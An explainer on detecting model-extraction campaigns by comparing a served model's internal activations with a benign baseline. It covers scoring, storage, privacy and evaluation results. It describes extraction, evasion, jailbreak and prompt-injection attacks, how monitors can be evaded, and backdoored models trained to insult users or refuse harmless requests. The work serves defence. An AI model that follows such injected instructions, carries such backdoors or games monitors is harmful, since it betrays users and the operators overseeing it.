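# Detecting anomalous query streams by recording how a model normally responds

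## What the method is and which attacks it is meant to catch

A company that serves an AI model can record, as a baseline, what happens inside the model during ordinary use. If an account's queries produce internal responses unlike those in the baseline, the company has a reason to look at that account. This form of anomaly detection needs no examples of attacks. It is mainly meant to catch attempts to copy a model through its public interface.

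Suppose an account sends 50,000 queries in a month. One asks for a summary of an encyclopedia paragraph, another asks a reading-comprehension question, and a third asks what a common drug does. A reviewer who read them one by one would find nothing to object to. The account's owner saves every answer and trains a second model on the 50,000 query-answer pairs until it responds much as the first one does. This is *model extraction*, often called a distillation attack when it is done to a language model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the original the target model and the copy the substitute model.

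Individual queries look harmless because attackers take them from natural sources. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) lists Wikipedia-like text, standard reading-comprehension prompts and medical questions among these sources. If anything reveals the attacker, it is the overall mix of queries. A defender should therefore examine the *query stream*, which is the sequence of inputs from one account, a group of accounts or all users together.

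An attacker needs little inside knowledge to copy a model. *A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes how to copy classifiers, which are models that sort images or texts into categories. The attacker takes a large pool of public data, such as a collection of Wikipedia articles, sends a random part of it to the target, and trains a first, poor substitute on the labels that come back. The attacker then runs the substitute over the whole pool, uses its guesses to choose the most useful items to send to the target next, and repeats the process to improve the copy. With 30,000 queries that returned only the top label, these substitutes agreed with their targets more often than substitutes trained on answers to random noise, by an average factor of 4.7 on image tasks and 2.1 on text tasks.

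### What the operator can see

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies each by a weight that training has fixed, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice replaces negative sums with zero, so that a unit with inputs x₁, x₂, … computes

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where the w's are its weights and b is a constant. The number a is the unit's *activation*. The first layer receives the input, the last produces the answer, and the layers in between are the hidden layers.

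The computation between layers is more complex in language models, but the same principle applies. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces a list of activations for every token, called the token's *hidden state* at that layer. In some of the models studied in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026), this list has about 4,096 entries, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces about four million numbers at a single layer.

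Customers never see a model's activations. A prediction service takes inputs and returns outputs, and usually reveals neither the model's architecture nor its weights, as Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) note in their survey of model stealing, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*. The operator has to compute the activations anyway to answer a query, so monitoring them takes little extra computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called *probes*, on the activations of Google's Gemini model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as a full language model reading the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

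### The four steps

1. **Record.** The operator runs traffic that it presumes benign through the model and stores activations from chosen layers. Benign traffic here means everything legitimate users send, including their tests, mistakes and automated scripts, and a fair amount of it looks odd.
2. **Summarise.** The operator boils the record down to a *baseline*. This can be as simple as an average hidden state and the usual spread around it. Chen and colleagues pooled roughly 206,000 safe examples for each model, sorted them into clusters by their internal features and, in their simpler method, kept the centre of each cluster.
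3. **Score.** Each new query gets an *anomaly score*, a number for how far it lies from the baseline. With cluster centres, the distance to the nearest one will do.
4. **Flag.** The operator takes a *window* of the stream, say 1,500 queries or one week, compares it as a whole with windows of benign traffic, and raises an alarm if the difference passes a threshold.

Chen and colleagues stop after the third step and judge inputs one at a time. Liu and colleagues carry out the fourth step, using windows of 1,500 queries, but they compare the text of the queries and do not use the target model's activations. The full method combines the two approaches.

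The larger the window, the more responses an attacker can collect before the monitor raises an alarm. If the alarm follows the first full window of 1,500 queries, the account in the example has collected 3% of the responses the attacker wants. Oliynyk and colleagues warn that a monitor can raise the alarm after the attacker has already copied the model.

### False alarms and missed attacks

A detector can go wrong in two directions, and each has its own rate. The *false positive rate* is the share of benign queries (or windows) that the detector flags. The *detection rate*, also known as the true positive rate, is the share of attack queries or windows that it flags. An invented batch of 1,000 queries shows how they work:

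| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign queries | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Attack queries | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| All queries | 63 | 937 | 1,000 |

The method flags 49 of 980 benign queries, a false positive rate of 5%, and 14 of 20 attack queries, a detection rate of 70%. The operator can't judge from these rates alone how far to trust an alarm. Benign queries outnumber attack queries by so much that only 14 of the 63 flagged queries, 22%, belong to an attack. A real service may handle millions of queries a day, so a 5% false positive rate on single queries would produce too many false alarms for people to check.

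Judging queries in windows takes far fewer decisions than judging them one at a time, and the decisions are often better. Liu and colleagues flagged 0.3% of benign windows and every window that came entirely from an attacker. When attack queries made up only 5% of a window (75 of 1,500), the detection rate fell to 59%.

### Working with and without examples of attacks

Detection built from benign traffic alone is *unsupervised*. For a supervised classifier, the operator instead collects and labels attacks, then trains a model to distinguish them from benign queries. Kramár and colleagues' probes are supervised, and their findings informed the probes that now run in the public version of Gemini.

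Supervised detectors catch more attacks than unsupervised ones when the attacks resemble the training examples. Chen and colleagues tested both on six language models, using harmful requests, toxic language and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) as the attacks. At a false positive rate of 5%, a supervised probe caught between 88% and 96% of attacks, depending on the model, while the best unsupervised method for each model caught between 36% and 73%. But *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an unsupervised detector that comes close to a supervised one on one of the four models tested. It needs only 200 clean examples, whereas the supervised detector needs labelled data for each combination of model and attack.

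The usual argument for training a detector without labels is that nobody can label an attack that nobody has seen. This holds up well as a criticism of supervised detectors. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained four of them on network traffic, each time leaving one family of attacks out of the training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, they caught nearly all attacks from the families they had trained on, but their average detection rates on the missing family were 76%, 40%, 26% and 23%. Results also varied between training runs. One detector caught 88% of unfamiliar botnet traffic after one run and none after the other four.

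Benign-only detectors don't necessarily do better. Zaro tested two at the same 1% false positive rate, and they caught 10.5% and 4.6% of attacks on average. They caught so few because, at that rate, an attack has to look stranger than 99% of benign traffic, which has a long tail of strange but harmless activity. The one exception was port scans, in which an attacker tries a machine's network ports to see which respond. One of the benign-only detectors caught 61% of these, while the best supervised detector trained without port scans caught 48%.

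Dropping labels gives a detector different blind spots, which don't depend on the attacks someone happened to collect, but it probably doesn't improve detection of new attacks across the board. Unsupervised detection may also work better on query streams than it did in Zaro's test. Zaro judged each network connection separately, whereas a thousand slightly unusual queries can add up to a clear signal even if none of them would be flagged alone.

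The drawback is that unfamiliar benign inputs look like harmful ones. When Chen and colleagues gave their detector two kinds of benign text that the baseline lacked, its false positive rate on benign inputs ranged from 12% to 92% across the six models. A company could face the same problem when new customers use its product in a new way. A correction lowered the rate to 4.1% or less, but it required small labelled samples of both the attacks and the new benign text, which removes part of the method's appeal. Supervised probes can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

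### Attacks that show in a stream

Evasion attacks, like model extraction, can take many queries. The attacker wants an *adversarial input*, one with small changes that make the model misclassify it. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, explain how this works even when the model returns only a label. The attacker repeatedly alters the input a little and uses the model's answers to search for the boundary where the label flips. This search naturally produces a run of near-identical queries.

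Privacy attacks try to extract information about a model's training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. To do this, the attacker looks for differences between the model's predictions on data it was trained on and its predictions on other data. In model inversion, the attacker tries to recover the training data itself.

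A single jailbreak is outside the method's scope. It may well get a high anomaly score, but the fourth step of the method needs a stream of messages.

Work on query monitoring focuses mostly on extraction, for practical reasons. Extraction needs large numbers of queries, so there is something to detect and time to act. The victim is the company that runs the service, which would pay for the detector and stands to lose the data, expertise and computing power that went into the model. Extraction also enables other attacks. Pal and colleagues note that someone with a copy can query it without limit and use it to craft adversarial inputs for the original or to run model inversion. The company can't monitor any of this because it happens on the attacker's own machine.

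### Older relatives in computer security

The idea goes back to Denning (1987), which proposed detecting break-ins by searching a computer system's audit records for abnormal patterns of use. The proposal included statistical profiles of each user's normal behavior, and it assumed no particular system or type of intrusion.

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) applied the idea to programs instead of users. A running program requests services from the operating system through system calls, such as "open", "read" and "close". For each call, the researchers recorded which calls came one, two or more places after it, and used these pairs to define normal behavior. In their example, the normal trace is eight calls long. Changing the fourth call produces 4 pairs that are not in the record, out of 18 possible, a mismatch of 22%.

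They then tried it on sendmail, a program that delivers email. The 112 test messages generated more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct pairs, so normal behaviour was compact. Real break-ins stood out less than the worked example might suggest. With windows of six calls, one break-in produced 4.1% mismatches and another only 0.3%.

Forrest and colleagues also listed attacks they expected to miss, including an intruder using another person's account. The programs run as they always do in that case, so their behavior doesn't reveal the intruder. An account used for model extraction is hard to detect for the same reason if its queries are ordinary.

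Attacks on prediction services became a separate research field in about 2016, and by Oliynyk and colleagues' count, research on defences caught up from 2018. Quiring and colleagues had already borrowed a defence from digital watermarking, the practice of hiding a mark in an image or recording. Some watermark detectors keep track of earlier queries, and doing the same hampered the extraction of decision trees, a simple type of classifier. Later monitors include PRADA, which checks the distances between a client's queries for unnatural regularities. According to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), most deployed defences still analyse one account at a time, so they are weak against distillation campaigns that spread queries over many accounts, as those of 2026 did.

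### Queries, outputs and internals

Some monitors, including PRADA and Liu and colleagues' detector, analyze the queries. Liu and colleagues' detector uses a small public language model to turn each query into a list of numbers, without using the target model. Such a monitor is easy to install and keeps working when the target model changes. However, an attacker can download the same public model and check how the queries would look to the defender.

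A monitor can also use the model's outputs. Oliynyk and colleagues describe one called HODA, which relies on how late in training the model's prediction for an input settles. Predictions tend to settle late for adversarial inputs and for inputs from outside the model's field.

The method monitors the model's *internals*, the activations in its hidden layers. The best argument for using them comes from image classifiers, where two images can look identical to a person but produce markedly different activations in the second-to-last layer. SeInspect, another monitor in the survey by Oliynyk and colleagues, uses this difference. It checks a user's latest batch of queries first, and goes through the whole history only if the batch looks suspicious. Other designs record less, for instance only which units switch on. Attackers also find it harder to practice evading a monitor that uses internals,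 since the interface doesn't expose them.

The case for using activations is less settled for language models. Liu and colleagues caught every window made up entirely of attacker queries using only the text of the queries. To justify using activations, they would have to improve detection on harder traffic, either windows that mix attacker and legitimate queries or attacker queries drawn at random from the same public sources that legitimate users draw on. Using activations also ties the baseline to one version of the model, because the same query produces different activations after an update and the operator has to record the baseline again.

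## Choosing what to record from the model

A language model produces far more activations than an operator can store, so an operator building a baseline has to choose which layers and tokens to record, and whether to keep the raw values or a smaller representation of them. These choices also determine how much of the customers' text someone could later recover from the log.

### Layers

Different layers of a language model represent different things. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct a 16-token Wikipedia passage from a single hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers. Of the six layers they tried, layer 10 was best for recovering sentence structure and layer 15 for names. The decoder recovered the general topic about equally well from layer 10 to layer 20.

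If an extraction campaign can be detected at all, it is probably by its mix of topics and tasks, so the middle layers are a reasonable first choice. This is a guess from experiments on text recovery, and a layer that preserves the topic well may not be the best one for telling attackers from customers.

Monitors for image classifiers usually record a layer near the output, where units respond to larger features of a scene. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter for harmful prompts, similarly records the second-to-last layer of a language model. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* gives some reason to record every layer instead of choosing one, because it found that different kinds of attack caused their largest disturbances at different depths.

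The operator also has to choose where in each layer to record. A layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, and "hidden state" usually means this total. *PreMaQ* (2026), a method for predicting the quality of code before a model writes it, compares activations from the attention part, the feed-forward part, the two combined, and the residual stream.

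Subtracting one layer's hidden state from the next gives what the later layer added. A record of these differences takes as much space as the states themselves. It contains the same information if the operator also keeps the first state, but it makes a sudden jump at one depth easier to see.

### Token positions

In most language models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's hidden state therefore reflects the whole prompt, which is why *PreMaQ* and many other methods record only that one. For a 1,000-token prompt, the record is 1,000 times smaller than if every token's hidden state were kept.

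The operator can instead combine all the positions by taking each unit's average over the tokens (mean pooling) or its highest value (max pooling). Averaging treats every token equally, so it dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry. It can also make different inputs look the same, a weakness that *AP-OOD* (2026) tries to fix. Suppose a unit's activations over three tokens are 4, 5 and 6 for a normal query, and 0, 5 and 10 for a strange one. Both average 5. The maximum separates these two queries, but it doesn't separate the second from a query with 9, 10 and 10.

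No option works best on every task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares them on three tasks about companies' environmental, social and governance practices. The last token worked best on the environmental task and max pooling on the other two.

For extraction, the right choice may depend on how the attacker writes prompts. The model uses the last token's state to predict what comes next, so that state probably reflects the request ("summarise this") more strongly than the details of a long passage above it. An attacker who reuses one instruction with thousands of different passages might therefore be easier to detect from the last token, while one who varies the instructions but takes every passage from the same source might be easier to detect from the average over all tokens.

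### Recording which neurons switch on

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, reduced each activation to a single bit. They worked on image classifiers for self-driving cars and wanted a warning whenever a network judged something unlike its training data. Their monitor works as follows:

1. After training, the engineers run the training images through the network again.
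2. For each image that the network classifies correctly, they look at one layer near the output. They write 1 for each neuron (another word for a unit) with an activation above zero, and 0 for the rest.
3. They store the resulting pattern with the others from the same class, such as "stop sign".
4. When the car is on the road, the monitor compares each new image's pattern with the stored patterns for whichever class the network has chosen. The number of positions in which two patterns differ is their *Hamming distance*. If no stored pattern lies within a chosen distance γ, the monitor gives a warning.

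For example, a layer might have six neurons, and the training set might have three correctly classified stop signs. The first sign produces the activations (2.3, 0.7, 0, 1.9, 0, 0), which become the pattern 110100. The other two produce the patterns 110110 and 100110.

The network now classifies two new images as stop signs. The first has the pattern 110010, which differs from the stored 110110 only in the fourth position, so the monitor warns if γ is 0 but not if γ is 1. The second image has the pattern 001011. Its nearest stored pattern, 100110, differs in four positions, so the monitor warns at any γ below 4.

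Increasing γ soon makes the monitor useless because it accepts too many patterns. Six neurons have 64 possible patterns. With these three stored, the monitor accepts 3 of the 64 at γ = 0, 16 at γ = 1, 38 at γ = 2 and 56 at γ = 3.

Cheng and colleagues chose γ using a separate set of labelled images, raising it until a flagged image was fairly likely to be one the network had misread. On handwritten digits, raising γ from 0 to 2 cut the share of images flagged from 7.66% to 0.6%. The network had misread 10.7% of the flagged images at γ = 0 and 31.7% at γ = 2, compared with 1.19% of all images. On stop signs, the monitor flagged about a third of the images at γ = 0 and 4.58% at γ = 3.

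This monitor checks one image at a time and was not designed with an attacker in mind. But the researchers noted that frequent warnings can show a development team that the incoming data has changed. A test for query streams applies the same reasoning to the queries from one account.

The on/off pattern mainly loses the size of each activation, so an image with the activations (0.1, 9.0, 0, 45.0, 0, 0) would leave the same pattern as the first stop sign. The researchers stored the patterns in binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that make lookups fast but become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, they monitored only the neurons that most influenced the decision. A hidden state with 4,096 values is far over that limit. Its values also have no natural "off" at zero because it is a running total, so an operator would need another cut-off, such as each value's average.

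### How later monitors changed the record

Later designs removed the size limit and kept more detail. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a version that stores the patterns as a plain table of bits. A graphics processor compares a new pattern with many rows at once, so the monitor needs no decision diagram.

Two bits per neuron can record which of four ranges an activation falls in. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) labels the ranges 00, 01, 10 and 11 from lowest to highest. This makes the Hamming distance harder to interpret, because a move from the lowest range to the highest changes two bits, and so does a move between the two middle ranges, which are next to each other.

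Other monitors record only the minimum and maximum of each neuron over the baseline, instead of patterns. With two neurons, these limits form a rectangle. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with five inputs. Three of them activate the first neuron at 0.1 to 0.2 and the second at 0.5 to 1.0. The other two activate the first at 0.6 to 1.0 and the second at 0.2 to 0.3. The rectangle therefore spans 0.1 to 1.0 on the first neuron and 0.2 to 1.0 on the second. A new input at (0.9, 0.9) falls inside it, although no baseline input is close to that point.

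Grouping the inputs first and drawing a box around each group fixes this. The box around the three inputs then ends at 0.2 on the first neuron, and the box around the other two ends at 0.3 on the second, so the point (0.9, 0.9) lies outside both. Wu and colleagues also draw boxes around inputs that the network got wrong, and their monitor returns "uncertain" when a new input falls into both kinds of box.

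In large models, a rule that warns whenever a query breaks a recorded minimum or maximum would also raise false alarms constantly. If the baseline contains 10,000 queries, the next ordinary query has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of setting a new minimum or maximum for any given value. A model with 32 layers of 4,096 values has 131,072 values at one token position, so an ordinary query will break about 26 limits on average. Some later monitors therefore warn only when the number of broken limits exceeds a set tolerance. A single odd query can also widen a limit permanently, so one customer's strange test can make the record less sensitive for all customers.

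### How much space each record takes

For the same model, at 2 bytes per value, one token position takes 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes of storage. The table assumes a million queries of 1,000 tokens each.

| What the operator keeps | Bytes per query | A million queries | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at every token | 262 million | 262 TB | Nothing from the hidden states |
| Hidden states at one token | 262,144 | 262 GB | The states at other tokens |
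| On/off patterns at one token | 16,384 | 16.4 GB | The size of each activation |
| One layer at one token | 8,192 | 8.2 GB | Whatever shows only at other depths |
| One four-byte score per layer | 128 | 128 MB | Which units were unusual, and in what direction |
| Minimum and maximum of each value | None | 0.5 MB in total | How common each value is, and which values occur together |
| The prompt's text, as token numbers | 4,000 | 4 GB | Nothing, but the model has to run again |

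Pooling over tokens takes the same space as keeping one token. The smallest records require the operator to choose a scoring method in advance. An operator who stores only 32 layer scores per query can change the alarm threshold later, but cannot try a new scoring method on old traffic.

An operator who already keeps prompts can leave the activations out of the log and recompute them when needed, as the last row of the table shows. The prompt text takes about 1/65 of the space of the hidden states at one token. It also stays useful after a model update, because the operator can run the old prompts through the new version to get a new baseline.

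Recording activations from a replay of the text seems to lose little compared with recording them during the live run. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a user's hint had changed a model's answer. Monitors using activations from an exact replay of the conversation did nearly as well as those using activations from the live run.

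They also altered the conversations before replaying them. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one. On one of the four models, the exact replay scored 0.96. Packing the conversation into a single message lowered this to 0.95, and paraphrasing the user's words lowered it to 0.88. Across all the settings, the exact replay beat the best altered version by at most 0.014. An operator who replays prompts should therefore keep the exact wording.

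These monitors were supervised and targeted a narrow kind of behaviour. An unsupervised score may be more sensitive to small numerical differences between a live run and a replay, so it would be safer to record the baseline and the new queries the same way, either both live or both by replay.

Recording from a smaller stand-in model takes even less storage. The patent document *Detection of privacy attacks on machine learning models* describes sending the same queries to a compact model that corresponds to the main one, then comparing the compact model's activations with its own baseline. A model with 12 layers of 768 values, the size of GPT-2 Small, would need 18.4 GB for a million queries recorded at one token each. The operator can also keep the same baseline when updating the main model. But the operator loses the main advantage of recording internals, which is seeing how the target itself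 responds. If the stand-in is a public model, attackers can also practise on it.

### Training data or live traffic

The operator has to run a set of inputs through the model to get a baseline. Cheng and colleagues used the training data, and so does *AdaptiveGuard*. The operator knows where this data came from, and it contains no queries from attackers, but it may not resemble what users send.

On a laboratory race track, Cheng had training images good enough to teach a network to steer, but small changes, such as in the light during the day, still caused false alarms. Cheng then calculated how far each neuron's activation could move if the input changed slightly, and recorded that range instead of a single value. False alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of images, and the monitor still caught darkness, ice and construction sites at about the same rate.

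The gap between training data and real queries is likely to be wider for language models, which learn mostly from documents, while customers send questions, code and the output of scripts. A training-data baseline could even favour an attacker who sends random encyclopedia passages. Language models have usually seen Wikipedia and similar public text in training, so these passages might look more normal than a real customer's half-finished spreadsheet formulas.

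Live traffic fixes the mismatch because it comes from the customers themselves. But it may contain attacks, which then become part of what counts as normal.

One intermediate option is to start with a small set of checked examples that resemble expected use, as the layer-difference detector in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* does. Another is to start with clean data and add harmless but unexpected inputs as they appear, as Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Their benchmark includes 500 harmless conversations in machine-translated Swahili to measure how often a monitor wrongly flags unfamiliar input as dangerous.

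An outside security firm may have neither training data nor live traffic. For this case, *Detection of privacy attacks on machine learning models* lists substitutes such as public data that resembles the training set, or random inputs that the firm adjusts until the model responds confidently. The firm can use these substitutes to learn about the model but not about its customers, so they seem like a poor basis for judging whether an account behaves normally.

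Live traffic is probably the better main source for extraction, with a checked sample as a reference. If the two diverge, someone should find out why before adding the new traffic to the baseline.

### What activation logs reveal about prompts

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that hidden states are not anonymous, even though they are long lists of numbers that no person can read.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under standard training conditions, two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. They also built a program that recovers the prompt from the model's weights and one layer's hidden states at every token. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the program tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state, then repeats the search at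 each later position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. It also recovered every 10-token prompt from compressed versions of two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different search and recovered up to 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly. Most errors were in common words such as "the" and "of". The search recovered names, technical terms and digits almost perfectly, and these are the parts of a prompt that customers have most reason to protect.

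Keeping only the last token's state makes it harder to recover a query from the log, but the log can still reveal sensitive text. Zhao and colleagues' *Rep2Text* decoder recovered about half the tokens of a 16-token passage from that state alone. With longer passages, it lost more of the wording but kept much of the topic. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that exact recovery from the last state is possible in principle, but they leave finding an efficient method to future work.

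Adding noise also limits how much of a prompt can be recovered. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) considers a provider that tries to reconstruct its users' prompts from noisy representations. At the noise level meant for actual use, the reconstructions' overlap with the original prompts scored 0.393 on a scale from 0 to 1. They contained some common phrases but did not reliably reproduce the medical details. The same noise would blur the differences that an anomaly score depends on.

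Smaller records reveal less about a prompt, but size alone is a poor guide to how much they reveal. The on/off patterns for one token take four times as much space as the prompt's token numbers, so they have more than enough room to encode the whole text. The 32 layer scores total 1,024 bits, which is too few to encode an arbitrary 1,000-token prompt from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, since that takes about 17,000 bits. But someone who can run the model could still test a guess by running a suspected prompt and checking whether the scores match.

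Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that stored hidden states need the same protection as the text that produced them, as do Słowikowski and Majewski. Activation logs should therefore have the same access limits and expiry dates as prompts, and when a customer asks for a prompt to be deleted, the operator should delete its hidden states too.

Some customers' contracts forbid the operator to store prompts. Saving the hidden states those prompts produce would defeat the purpose of such a clause, even if it mentions only prompts. The operator can still compute a score in memory while the model answers, add the hidden states to running totals that pool many customers' queries, and discard the rest. A total over very few queries would not protect the customer, since the total for a single query is that query's hidden state.

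This arrangement makes the later steps harder. The operator has no old prompts to replay after a model update, and reviewers have no text to read after an alarm. If the operator leaves these customers out of the baseline, their traffic may look strange only because hospitals and law firms ask different questions from other customers.

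## Scoring one query against the baseline

The simplest anomaly scores measure how far a query's activations lie from the benign average. Deciding what counts as far is hard because a hidden state has thousands of values, some of which vary much more than others, and many of which rise and fall together.

### From one activation to many

Suppose unit A's activation averages 10 over the benign queries, with a standard deviation (the typical size of a departure from the average) of 2. A new query activates it at 13. The *z-score* is the departure divided by the standard deviation:

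z = (13 − 10) / 2 = 1.5

If the activations are normally distributed, about 13% of benign queries lie at least this far from the average, so this value alone isn't enough to raise an alarm.

For several units, the operator can compute a z-score for each and combine them the way Pythagoras's theorem combines the sides of a triangle:

D = √(z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²)

Dividing by the standard deviation first stops units that always swing widely from drowning out a small but unusual change in a steadier unit.

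Whether a given D is large depends on d, the number of units. Each squared z-score averages 1 over benign traffic, so D is usually close to the square root of d. For a hidden state with 4,096 values, a typical benign query scores about 64. If the values were independent, almost all benign queries would score between 62 and 66. The operator therefore needs the scores of benign queries to judge whether a new score is unusually high.

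### Values that move together

Real activations are correlated. Suppose unit B averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4, and A and B usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9 (1 would mean they moved in perfect step). The new query activates A at 13 and B at 14, so the z-scores are 1.5 and −1.5, neither of which is unusual. The formula above gives D = 2.1, and if the two units were independent, about one benign query in ten would score higher.

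But benign queries with a high A nearly always have a high B, while this query has a high A and a low B. The difference between the two z-scores measures how unusual that is. Over benign traffic, this difference averages zero and has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, so its standard deviation is 0.45. The new query's difference is 3, or 6.7 standard deviations. The sum of its z-scores is exactly average and adds nothing to its distance from the baseline, which is therefore 6.7. Under a normal distribution, fewer than one benign query in a billion would be this far from the baseline. A query with A at 13 and B at 26 has z-scores of the same size, but its distance is only 1.5.

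The *Mahalanobis distance*, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, does the same for any number of values:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of activations for the new query, and μ is the list of benign averages. Σ is the covariance matrix, which has each activation's variance on the diagonal and each pair's covariance elsewhere. The covariance of A and B is their correlation times both standard deviations, 0.9 × 2 × 4 = 7.2. Multiplying by the inverse, Σ⁻¹, is the matrix version of dividing by the variance. In effect, it splits the query's departure from the averages into uncorrelated directions, like the sum and the difference above, and measures each against its own spread. If all the covariances are zero, only the diagonal matters, and the formula reduces to the simple combination of z-scores, which is the *diagonal* version of the distance.

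### Too few examples for too many dimensions

The operator has to estimate Σ from the baseline, and for 4,096 values it contains about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances. If the baseline has 200 queries, they can vary in at most 199 directions once the operator subtracts their average, so the estimated variance in the other 3,897 directions is zero. The estimated Σ has no inverse, because inverting it would require dividing by those zero variances.

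Even with more examples than dimensions, the distance can be unreliable. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, explain that the usual estimate makes the largest variances too large and the smallest too small. The distance formula divides by these variances, so a variance that is too small makes a harmless query look distant. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction, and the operator estimates it for 32 values from 200 examples. A large-sample formula behind one of their plots puts the estimates between about 0.36 and 1.96. In the direction with the smallest estimate, a query one standard deviation from the average would appear to be about 1.7 standard deviations away.

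Their remedy is *shrinkage*, which mixes the estimate with something cruder but more stable:

Σ* = (1 − w) S + w m I

S is the covariance matrix estimated from the sample, m is the average variance, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The cruder matrix, mI, treats all values as equally variable and uncorrelated. This is usually wrong, but it hardly changes from sample to sample, whereas S is right on average and noisy in any one sample. A mixture of the two can be closer to the truth than either. The best weight is

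w = b² / (a² + b²)

where b² is the expected squared error of S and a² is the squared error of mI. A small sample makes b² large, which calls for more shrinkage. Nobody knows a² or b² exactly, but Ledoit and Wolf show how to estimate the weight from the sample itself. In their simulations, the theory was a good guide from about 20 observations and 20 variables upwards.

Shrinkage also weakens real correlations. In the example with units A and B measured in z-scores, a shrinkage weight of 0.3 lowers the correlation from 0.9 to 0.63, and the odd query's distance falls from 6.7 to 3.5. At a weight of 1, the correlation disappears and the distance returns to 2.1.

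### Layerwise convergence fingerprinting, step by step

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* uses the diagonal version of the distance within each layer, where there are thousands of values. It then combines the scores across layers using a full covariance matrix with Ledoit and Wolf's shrinkage, since there are only 28 to 48 of them. The idea is that a hidden state changes in fairly regular steps as the model processes a benign prompt, while a prompt that diverts the model causes an unusual jump at some point.

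To build the baseline, the operator runs 200 clean examples through the model. The method then scores a new prompt before the model has written any of its answer:

1. Take the hidden state h of the prompt's last token at every layer, and subtract each layer's state from the next: δ_ℓ = h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ.
2. Give each layer a distance. For every entry of δ_ℓ, subtract the average over the clean examples and divide by their standard deviation, then combine the results as in the diagonal version. This gives one number per layer, s_ℓ.
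3. Turn each s_ℓ into a z-score by comparing it with the clean examples' distances at the same layer. Without this step, layers with large typical distances would dominate.
4. Combine the layers' z-scores into a single score D with the Mahalanobis formula and the shrunken covariance matrix. Several layers that are each slightly off, in a combination that clean prompts rarely produce, can then add up to a high score.
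5. Flag the prompt if D exceeds a threshold.

The threshold comes from the same 200 examples. An example used to fit the covariance matrix lies closer to the baseline than a new prompt would, so scoring it against that matrix would make the threshold too low. The researchers therefore leave out each example in turn, refit the matrix on the other 199, and score the one they left out. They set the threshold so that 10% of these scores lie above it, aiming for a false positive rate of 10%.

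One test prompt asks a model to find the payment amount in an email. On Llama-3-8B, the clean prompt scored 3.52 against a threshold of 5.15. When the email also contained an instruction to ignore the question and answer in cipher, the score rose to 19.02. With an instruction that contained malicious code, the score was 8.41.

The researchers chose to record differences between layers because, of the 16 signals they compared on Llama-3, these best separated clean prompts from attacks. Scoring only the third-from-last layer worked slightly better than combining all the layers on Gemma-2-9B, because the attacks showed up near that layer. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, it missed 14.2% of attacks, compared with 0.9% for all the layers combined. Using all the layers is safer for an operator who doesn't yet know where attacks show up in a model.

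### Results by type of attack

The researchers tested three kinds of attack, including the *backdoor*, a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that stays dormant until a trigger, such as a particular word, appears in the prompt. They planted two behaviours, insulting the user and refusing harmless requests, with seven kinds of trigger in each of four models, for a total of 56 combinations. The triggers almost always worked without a monitor. With the monitor, an average of 0.7% still worked on Gemma-2-9B, 0.9% on Qwen2.5-7B, 1.3% on Qwen2.5-14B and 4.2% on Llama-3-8B.

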